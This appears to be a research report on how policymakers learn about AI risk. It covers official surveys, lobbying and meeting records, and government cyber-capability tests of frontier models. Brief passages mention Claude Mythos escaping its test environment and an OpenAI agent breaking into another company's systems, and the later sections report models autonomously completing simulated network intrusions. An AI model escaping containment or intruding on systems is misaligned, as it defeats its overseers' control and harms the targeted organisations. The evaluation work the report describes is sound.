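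The answers were confidential, so most respondents had little reason to be diplomatic, though the 16 interviewees may have felt more pressure to sound responsible. Timing probably affected the answers too. The survey opened on April 30, 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, and closed on July 15, six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Respondents might well give higher numbers now.

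### What members of Congress say

Sitting legislators are hard to survey, but they often speak in public. In January 2026 an independent analyst spent a few hundred dollars having Anthropic's Claude search the web for statements on AI by every member of Congress. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

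Claude found no substantial statement from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members, from both parties, seemed to take AGI seriously. The members most worried about a threat to humanity were mostly Democrats, although the analyst thought the overall pattern looked mostly like noise. Members of both parties talked about China, and the most conservative members were more likely to treat it as the only thing that mattered.

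The analyst warned that politicians often change their positions, that summarizing beliefs is subjective, and that scores from a language model are noisy. AI had also written much of the code. Checks of the quotations found few errors, but the evidence for some of the classifications is weak. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is among the 20 or so because he said AI would probably be one of the century's most consequential technologies, and many people who don't expect AGI would agree with that.

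A less public event three months later, an April 16 roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives, academics and think tanks, gave a different impression. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press account reposted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat, reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put sensible guardrails in place, and Min feared "a revolution".

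None of these three was among the 20 or so members in the January analysis. They may have become more worried after January, since Anthropic had just announced Mythos and many members brought it up. Or they may already have been worried but said nothing that a web search would find. Either way, a member's silence in January was poor evidence of indifference. Burlison praised the industry, compared one panelist's automated manufacturing to Star Trek, and asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies.

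The roundtable still did not show what anyone privately believed. A journalist quoted the members by name, and Crane asked a question without answering it. The account also leaves out members who did not attend. But Crane, a conservative Republican, had little to gain from raising human extinction as a courtesy to a panel of AI executives, so his question probably reflected some real concern.

Ministers' formal answers reveal even less about what they believe. In February 2026 a member of the British Parliament asked how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied that "many experts" took the possibility seriously, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. He could have written that whether or not he found those experts convincing, so his answer shows only that the possibility was respectable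 enough for a minister to acknowledge publicly.

### Wanting rules without fearing takeover

Officials can also change what they want done about AI without changing much of what they expect from it. The best evidence comes from an older survey of American county, municipal and township officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) analyzed answers from 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys local and state officials, drew both samples at random.

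The officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect on the country by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. But in the main analysis, their expectations about 17 specific effects of AI, including surveillance, jobs and great-power war, did not change by a statistically significant amount.

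One explanation is that ChatGPT made AI seem more urgent to local officials without teaching them much about any particular danger. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, and because they surveyed different people each year, they can't tell which individuals changed their minds. If this explanation is right, a highly visible product built more support for regulation in one year than most campaigns could, without making any argument about risk.

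Before answering the survey's questions about the long term, a randomly chosen group of officials also read a sentence telling them to think about local children who might still be alive in 2100. This moved the average answer by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. A single sentence is a weak test of persuasion, but the result is a reason not to expect much from clever ways of framing the future.

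About half of the local officials said they didn't feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI. That is slightly embarrassing to admit, so they were probably sincere. It is easier to agree that the government should regulate AI, and some of that support might disappear once a particular rule had opponents. The sample didn't include state or federal officials, and the list of 17 effects didn't include loss of control. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, paid for the data collection.

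Federal officials seem to want more regulation too. In Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), 51% of respondents put AI among the three areas most in need of additional federal regulation, compared with 34% for cryptocurrencies and 27% for healthcare costs. Penta, which advises companies on Washington, surveyed 2,060 people between February 3 and April 20, 2026.

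At least 1,525 of the 2,060 respondents were not voting members of Congress, which has only 535. Penta Group describes the respondents as policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, along with "key opinion formers", who may not be officials. It doesn't break the result down by group or give a response rate.

The question about regulation is also very broad. An official could choose AI out of worry about deepfakes, out of worry about AI takeover, or as an ally of the labs who wants a light national law to override stricter state laws. Lobbyists on either side could cite the 51% as support, and advocates shouldn't assume that these officials share their reasons.

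### Whom officials hear from

The Penta survey did ask about AI as a source of opinions. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that 27% of respondents said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, which put it on par with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research and for writing or editing documents. Republicans were more likely to use it daily (69%, against 57% of Democrats), and Democrats were more than twice as likely to avoid it altogether.

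American officials now get some of their views from products made by AI companies. This doesn't mean that chatbots argue for their makers' interests. The question was about topics in general, so an aide who uses a chatbot to understand crop insurance counts toward the 27%. Some of the increase may also come from people being more willing to admit they use AI. But when an official asks a chatbot how dangerous AI is, the answer comes from one more source that a company built. Axios suggests that the gap in use between the parties could affect how each understands the technology.

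Respondents to the national security survey raised the influence of companies without prompting. When asked an open question about the most significant gap in the security community's understanding of AI, many answered that the government lacked the technical staff to check what vendors told it. One wrote that policymakers could become "overly reliant on industry claims", and another that they were poorly equipped to separate hype from technical reality.

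Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't report how many people made this point. The respondents were also mostly describing the community around them, and people see a colleague's dependence more easily than their own. Dependence also doesn't always produce trust. A vocal minority rejected AGI as a useful idea for policy, and some accused companies of manipulating the definition to attract investment. A lab's warning about AGI may make officials like these worry less.

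In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts, producing the most systematic account of how companies reach officials. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked what was missing and which ways mattered most in AI.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
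| Advocacy | Make their case directly, in meetings, at dinners or on panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or supply the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold some facts and promote others | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence the press that officials read | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favors such as speaking invitations | 4 |
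| Procedural obstruction | Delay or disrupt official work, such as standard-setting | 1 |
| Information overload | Submit more material than officials can assess | 1 |

Other channels, including the revolving door between government and industry jobs, came up in between three and six interviews each.

Agenda-setting is hard to detect in a survey of beliefs. Interviewees said that companies told policymakers the United States must avoid regulation to beat China, or presented safety and innovation as opposites. An official who accepts either framing may still tell a pollster that AI is dangerous, but never get around to addressing the danger. Legislators often mention China in congressional statements, which fits this account, although they have many reasons of their own to worry about China.

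The interviews also suggest how prestige helps companies influence officials. One expert said that some companies promote the image of "builders" who understand AI too well to fear it, which makes outside critics sound ignorant. Another thought that elected officials liked being close to "the cool tech CEO". A former congressional staffer recalled something similar from the cryptocurrency industry, where an exchange had hired former senior officials who gave Congress a mixture of helpful information and points that suited the company. Theory predicts roughly this mixture from experts with a stake in the outcome, and a busy staffer will find it difficult to separate the two.

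Wendy Wagner's theory that companies overwhelm agencies with detail got little support and came up in only one interview. That may be because there were few American AI rules in early 2024 for companies to file comments on.

These counts measure the number of interviews in which a channel was treated as important, not the number of officials who changed their minds because of it. Only two interviewees had worked in Congress, and one still worked there. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Some of those groups compete with companies for officials' attention and may notice corporate influence more readily than their own. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewees also saw a list of possible channels before answering, which may have increased the number they named.

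Officials occasionally name their sources. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, justified her concern about AI by pointing to experts who had helped create it. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cited President Trump's AI action plan when he called for research on controlling AI. Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, can draw on his own experience. Many members at the April roundtable were alarmed by Anthropic's own announcement about Mythos. These examples suggest that scientists, party leaders and labs all matter, but officials have a reason to name the sources that sound most authoritative, and few would publicly credit a lobbyist.

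Researchers have hardly studied this question directly. Hatz and colleagues called for work on the sources of officials' knowledge gaps and on how training, expert panels and public debates affect their readiness to deal with AI. None of the three surveys published results on where officials first heard about loss of control, whom they believed, or what changed their minds. A better survey might ask officials whether they had heard of one specific fact, such as Mythos's escape from its test environment, from whom, and what they had thought before hearing it. People often misremember such things, so researchers would still need to compare the answers with records of whom the officials met.

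## Hearings, comments, meetings and lobbying records: who reaches officials

Governments publish much about who talks to officials. Congress releases hearing transcripts, American agencies post the comments they receive on proposed rules, British ministers list their meetings, and companies that lobby in Washington must report what they spend. Unlike survey answers, these records don't depend on an official's memory or candor. But each covers only one kind of contact, and the meeting and spending records show little of what anyone said.

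### Witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings

In 2023 and 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted the 21 witnesses by affiliation and looked for recurring claims in the 15 hours of testimony. She found that industry witnesses and senators shared three assumptions: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead it to protect the country's values and interests.

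Leach's best evidence concerns the benefits of AI. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company hoped to build tools that would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that its current systems couldn't do this. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without repeating Altman's caveat.

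The evidence that senators got the other two ideas from these witnesses is weaker. Leach notes that Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, and Senator Cory Booker both said the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also raised his worry about AI that reinforces Chinese Communist values at the first hearing. The executive Leach quotes, who warned against China's approach to regulation, didn't testify until the fifth. Some senators may have picked up these ideas earlier, from companies in private meetings or from the press, but hearing transcripts can't show that.

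Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten of sixteen as industry, but her appendix lists 21 people. She classifies eight of them purely as industry. Another five have a partial or past connection to it, including some of the industry's best-known critics, such as Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee.

Safety advocates therefore did reach these senators. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both testified at the second hearing, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Blumenthal took the danger seriously, saying at that hearing that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he didn't expect a pause because companies were in a "gold rush". Leach attributes his doubt to a belief that AI is inevitable, though Blumenthal may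 just have been predicting what companies and Congress would do.

Leach is a critic of the industry and regards much of what it promises as hype. An idea that suits companies can still be true, so its popularity among senators doesn't prove that anyone misled them. She quotes representative passages but doesn't count how often each theme came up, so it's hard to judge how dominant the three assumptions were.

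### Comments on proposed rules

When an American agency proposes a rule, it generally has to accept written comments from anyone and consider them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI issued by ten federal agencies. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments, mainly dropping those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals.

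They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to extract the citations from each comment, and checked its accuracy against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. They sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites. The table compares each kind of commenter with a business that wrote a comment of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources cited (business = 1) | Research articles cited (business = 1) |
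|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Civil society organization | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture agencies through superior information. They also note that companies often call for "evidence-based" policy while citing less evidence than almost everyone else.

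This doesn't refute Wendy Wagner's theory that companies overwhelm agencies with detail, because the comparison holds comment length constant. Counting citations also misses information that only a lab has. An engineer's account of how a company tests its models might cite nothing and still be the most useful comment an agency receives. The business category also covers every company that commented, and the labs are a small part of it. The results fit a simpler explanation, that outsiders supply published research because that is what they have, while the labs' advantage is knowing facts that nobody has published.

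Advocates also promote their own work. About 56% of 779 commenters cited something their own organization had produced, and 38 commenters made 55% of all such citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organizations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups. An agency has as much reason to check who produced the sources in a nonprofit's heavily footnoted comment as in a company's.

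Tran and colleagues couldn't measure whether the comments changed any rules, partly because many of the proposals haven't yet led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the time when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to defend their rules in court. Even a comment that an agency discusses at length may have had no effect.

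### British ministers' meetings

British departments publish a list of their ministers' outside meetings every quarter. The largest count of those about AI comes from a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, which covers the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025. They found at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with industry, including 314 at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), or about five a week. They counted 8.7 industry voices at DSIT for every non-industry voice. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

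The authors disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, which briefs legislators about the risk of human extinction from AI. They published the figures in an assessment of ControlAI's campaign, to show the opposition it faced. The ratio and the total must also be based on different counts, because 28 non-industry voices and a ratio of 8.7 to 1 imply about 244 industry voices, not 314.

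Companies also dominate the government's own meeting lists, but by a smaller margin. In the list that DSIT (2025) published for July to September 2025, 35 entries mention AI in the stated purpose. About 23 of these meetings were with businesses, four were mixed events, and eight were with others, such as the University of Oxford, the Gates Foundation and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Business meetings therefore outnumbered those with others by roughly three to one. In the list from DSIT (2025) for January to March, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had about 28 such meetings with businesses and six with others, or nearly five to one.

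Different counting rules could explain much of the gap. In July 2025 a junior minister held one roundtable on public attitudes to AI with 21 organizations, most of them nonprofits, including the Trades Union Congress and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Depending on the rule, this counts once, as a meeting, or 21 times, once for each organization. The ratio of 8.7 to 1 is therefore best treated as a high estimate, while a ratio of at least 3 to 1 seems safe for the periods checked.

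Most of the business meetings in these lists were about investment, data centers or the use of AI in public services. None of the 35 entries from the summer of 2025 mentions loss of control. But a one-line description can omit topics that were discussed. According to the list, Kyle met Anthropic's Dario Amodei in February 2025 to discuss a forthcoming agreement and Britain's "AI ecosystem". Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) describes documents, released under freedom of information law, which show that artificial general intelligence also came up in meetings with AI leaders that quarter.

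Many contacts don't appear in the ministers' lists. UKTN (2025) found from separate disclosures that DSIT's senior officials met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024, more than any other company. Ministers' political advisers may matter more than ministers or senior officials, but DSIT publishes the advisers' meetings only with senior media figures. Members of Parliament don't have to publish their meetings, so ControlAI, which concentrates on backbenchers, barely appears in these records. According to the forum post, it has had about one ministerial meeting.

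### Lobbying money in Washington

American law requires companies to report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic both set records in 2026.

| Period in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1.56 million | about $1.0 million |
| April to June | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |
| First half in total | $3.53 million | $2.22 million |
| July to September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |

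Anthropic's first-half total was nearly triple its spending a year earlier, and OpenAI's was nearly double. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Both labs still spend less than the technology giants. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

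*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23% more in the third quarter than in the second, and 61% more than a year earlier. It put their total at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the discrepancy to accounting, since Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. That makes it hard to compare the companies with one another, but it doesn't obviously explain a gap of $1.7 million. Spending clearly rose, though, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's own filings show that together they spent about 15% more than in the previous quarter.

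The filings omit most of the information needed to assess influence. Anthropic's report for the first quarter of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) gave a single spending figure and a list of subjects that ranged from export controls and Pentagon purchasing to health care and the Census Bureau's budget. It didn't divide the money among them or state whether the company supported or opposed any of the bills it named. It listed the House, the Senate and the White House as the places the company had lobbied, but no individual officials. Researchers therefore can't use the filings to test the theory that lobbyists mostly visit people who already agree with them.

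An executive who spends less than a fifth of their working time lobbying generally doesn't have to register, so a chief executive's visit to a senator may go unrecorded. Companies report campaign contributions separately, to the Federal Election Commission, and federal filings don't cover state lobbying.

The filings don't show which side a company took, so these totals combine money spent supporting a testing law with money spent opposing it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight.

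### Nvidia and the chip ban

Nvidia's campaign to sell chips to China shows why spending and meetings can't prove influence. For years the US government barred the company from selling its most advanced AI chips there, which cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump several times. Trump relaxed the ban in July 2025 and lifted it in December, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

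Nvidia spent more on lobbying and got the decision it wanted, but the spending may not have caused the result. Companies lobby hardest when a decision is open, so Nvidia may have been responding to the opportunity. Huang might have persuaded Trump in person, in which case the lobbyists hardly mattered. Trump might also have wanted to allow the sales anyway, perhaps to help his trade negotiations with China. Anthropic, which wanted strict controls on chips, was spending more on lobbying in the same period and lost.

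To establish whether Huang changed Trump's mind, one would need to know what Trump intended before their meetings, what Huang told him, and whether other advisers were recommending the same thing. Even a complete log of the meetings wouldn't show whether Trump had already decided before he met Huang.

### Moving between government and the labs

Lobbying filings also list some former officials who now work for labs. Anthropic's first-quarter report names seven lobbyists, three of them new. One had been a special assistant to President Biden and his liaison with the Senate until January 2025. Another had worked at the Pentagon and then as a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026, so he was lobbying for Anthropic within about three months of leaving Congress. The third had worked for the Financial Services Committee until 2012.

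The report lists no government jobs for the other four, but Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, reports that one of them had worked in the House for three and a half years. A researcher who relied on a single filing would undercount these moves.

Similar moves happen in Britain. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, was running Meta's global affairs when Kyle, then technology secretary, met him. The department released its briefing for that meeting in response to a freedom of information request, but disclosed only part of what the requester had asked for (DSIT, 2025).

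People also move from labs into government, as Jade Leung did when she left OpenAI and later joined the AI Security Institute. A testing body needs staff who know how labs work, and such people are hard to find outside labs. These recruits may share their old employer's assumptions, but they may also know which questions it would rather avoid, and a career history doesn't show which is the case.

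Former lab employees can help officials without joining the government. The Senate subcommittee devoted its last AI hearing to "Insiders' Perspectives", with witnesses including Saunders and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. They had seen from the inside how a lab worked and no longer had to defend it. People like these are probably the most valuable allies safety advocates can bring to a hearing.

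### Should companies help write the rules?

In April 2026 Altman published a blueprint for how the government should regulate AI. In *Debatable*, a column for the news site Semafor, Chalfant (2026) asked three people how much say the industry should have. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a group that opposes corporate influence in government, answered that AI companies "should be the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". He argued that corporations exist to enrich their shareholders, so officials have no reason to treat their proposals as public-spirited.

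Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, took the opposite view. His group is affiliated with a super PAC (a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that supports the industry. He called regulating AI while keeping its builders at arm's length a "dangerous fantasy" and predicted that this would produce "ignorant policy".

Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a more careful version of the argument. He said governments often don't know what questions to ask, while companies know about new capabilities and how well tests work. He argued that rules that ignored this knowledge would be useless at best and could do harm. But he also said that campaign money and the movement of staff between government and industry had damaged the trust that cooperation requires.

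Hauser and Leamer agree that the government should collect as much information as it can from companies, and that academics, voters and others should have a role. They disagree about whether the company that supplies the facts should also propose the rule.

A company's expert advice is hard to separate from its self-interest. At the first Senate hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery urged Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She was giving an expert opinion about where harm arises, but her proposal would also spare companies from rules on the models they build. Similarly, a lab that advises Congress on which safety test to require is sharing its expertise while helping choose the test it will have to pass.

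Leamer's argument shows that officials need to hear from companies, but not that companies need to draft the law. Chilukuri's argument is harder to answer, because officials without technical staff can't tell which parts of a company's advice are facts and which are preferences. He proposes narrowing the gap in expertise between government and industry, but admits that this will take time. Until then, officials who want to write the rules themselves will have to trust companies on many of the facts.

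## Tests of AI models by governments and outside evaluators

Governments test AI models so that officials don't have to rely on AI labs' own claims about what the models can do. In 2026 AISI confirmed two alarming accounts of AI hacking ability, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, using tests that neither company had designed. But the labs still decide which unreleased models testers see and for how long, and the published results provide little evidence about whether people could lose control of AI.

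### How a government test runs

Testing an unreleased model takes six steps, and the lab can influence the evidence at most of them.

1. A government body asks for a model, or the lab offers one. AISI and CAISSI have only voluntary agreements, so the lab can refuse, or not mention that a model exists.
2. The lab supplies a version of the model. Developers frequently give the American center models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If the safeguards were on, a refusal would show only that they had worked. Testers have to trust that the version they receive is otherwise the one the lab will sell or use.
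3. The clock starts. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model in the middle of the month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A lab largely sets this window, because it decides when to hand over the model and when to launch.
4. The testers choose the tasks, the tools and the computing budget, and run the tests. The lab has least control here.
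5. The testers may show the lab their findings before they publish. The lab can then correct errors and repair weaknesses, but it may also be able to soften the report. The evaluation group METR disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.
6. The government decides what to publish. AISI released its Astra results on December 1, after the launch. CAISSI can test in classified settings and has stopped publishing its research.

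CAISI has no statutory authority to delay or block a model's release after a bad result, or to disclose its findings, according to the website of Tech Jack Solutions, a technology consultancy. A lab might still act on a bad result, and NIST lists voluntary product improvements among the purposes of its agreements.

Short testing windows are more limiting as models take on longer tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt at AISI's hardest hacking test took 15.4 hours, so a four-day window would fit only about six attempts run one after another. Testers can run many attempts at once, but that doesn't give them more time to study the results, notice a flaw in the test and try again.

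### What gives testers access

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in 2024. When the center added three more companies in May 2026, it said it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Experts from other agencies can join the tests through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, so the findings can reach national security officials without becoming public.

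A separate White House framework now covers the most advanced models. An executive order of June 2 gave the administration 60 days to write it, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that it was finished. According to Forlini (2026) in Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, participation is voluntary, and companies may submit a model up to 30 days before its public release. The order rules out a mandatory license. Only selected companies would see the framework's details.

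Other terms are known only from leaks. The framework exempts lower-cost "open" models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026). The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarizes Axios' interviews with three people connected to the order. It reports that the government will examine models in secure environments and keep its test methods classified, and that the companies' own employees face limits on using a model during the 30-day review. Nobody outside the process can confirm the limits on employees, but if the report is right, the framework restricts internal use, which outside scrutiny usually misses.

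The order called for the framework to define which models qualify. Because the text is secret, outsiders don't know the definition or who decides when a lab and the government disagree about it. The White House had not released the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Critics on the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote on X that the country couldn't regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

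A columnist for Semafor thought the critics misunderstood the framework's purpose. He argued that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, and that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a good reason to keep attack methods and test results secret, but a weaker one for hiding which models qualify, who decides and how long a review lasts, since knowing these would help an attacker very little.

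The exemption for open models may also become harder to justify. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects openly available models to match the hacking skill of OpenAI's Astra models during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). His estimate is based on AISI's finding that open models lag the best ones by four to six months. Once anyone can download such a model, its developer can't reliably enforce any safeguards on it.

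The European Union has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model through a programming interface or to its source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the European market, so the AI Office may have no power over a model that a lab keeps in-house or offers only to Americans.

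According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed making the American center the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. The center would also measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The same plan would write recent state AI laws into federal law and bar states from making their own. This would replace several regulators with one whose powers OpenAI had helped design, though the company may well think a strong national tester is good policy.

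### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that some specialists accused Anthropic of hyping. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that AISI had also run the same hacking tests on models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier systems.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one set of tests in which a model had to break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded at 73% of the expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

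AISI also tested models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

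Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. But a single success was enough to show that an AI model could carry out the whole attack, which was the more important question for officials.

AISI therefore agreed with Anthropic that Mythos was a real advance, but was more cautious about what the model could do outside a test. AISI had told Mythos to attack and had given it access to the network, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed a simulation of an industrial site, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the industrial equipment.

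This was more useful to an official than Anthropic's warning or the accusation of hype, because it confirmed the danger and identified who was most exposed. That suggested a practical response, which was basic security for small organizations.

The reassuring part of the assessment went out of date in May, when a newer version of Mythos cleared all of AISI's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new estimate too. AISI didn't know whether this was a lasting acceleration or a single jump.

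### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026

AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company. The test simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with protected administrator accounts, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated security software. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no deliberate way in. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target.

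Each model started on a machine connected to the network, with no login credentials. It had to obtain the research section administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). AISI gave it no guidance beyond this goal. The table combines figures from Help Net Security and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
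|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 attempts suggest a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations. The result surprised AISI, which had expected no public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying the test "was solved the first time we used it".

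AISI also disclosed that a wrongly configured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI's own review had missed this error. The test therefore shows what the Astra models can do after an attacker has gained a foothold, but provides much less evidence about whether they could gain one. The error probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. AISI plans to fix the configuration and test models from both inside and outside the network.

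AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, because a larger budget, better tools or a human partner could improve the results. But the findings do not establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because the models' safeguards and one important Windows protection were off, no security team was watching, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most companies use.

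Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. But he said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

OpenAI and AISI had little reason to disagree about the models' hacking skill. OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "critical" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework, an admission against its interests, and AISI's independent test supported that rating. OpenAI didn't comment on AISI's results.

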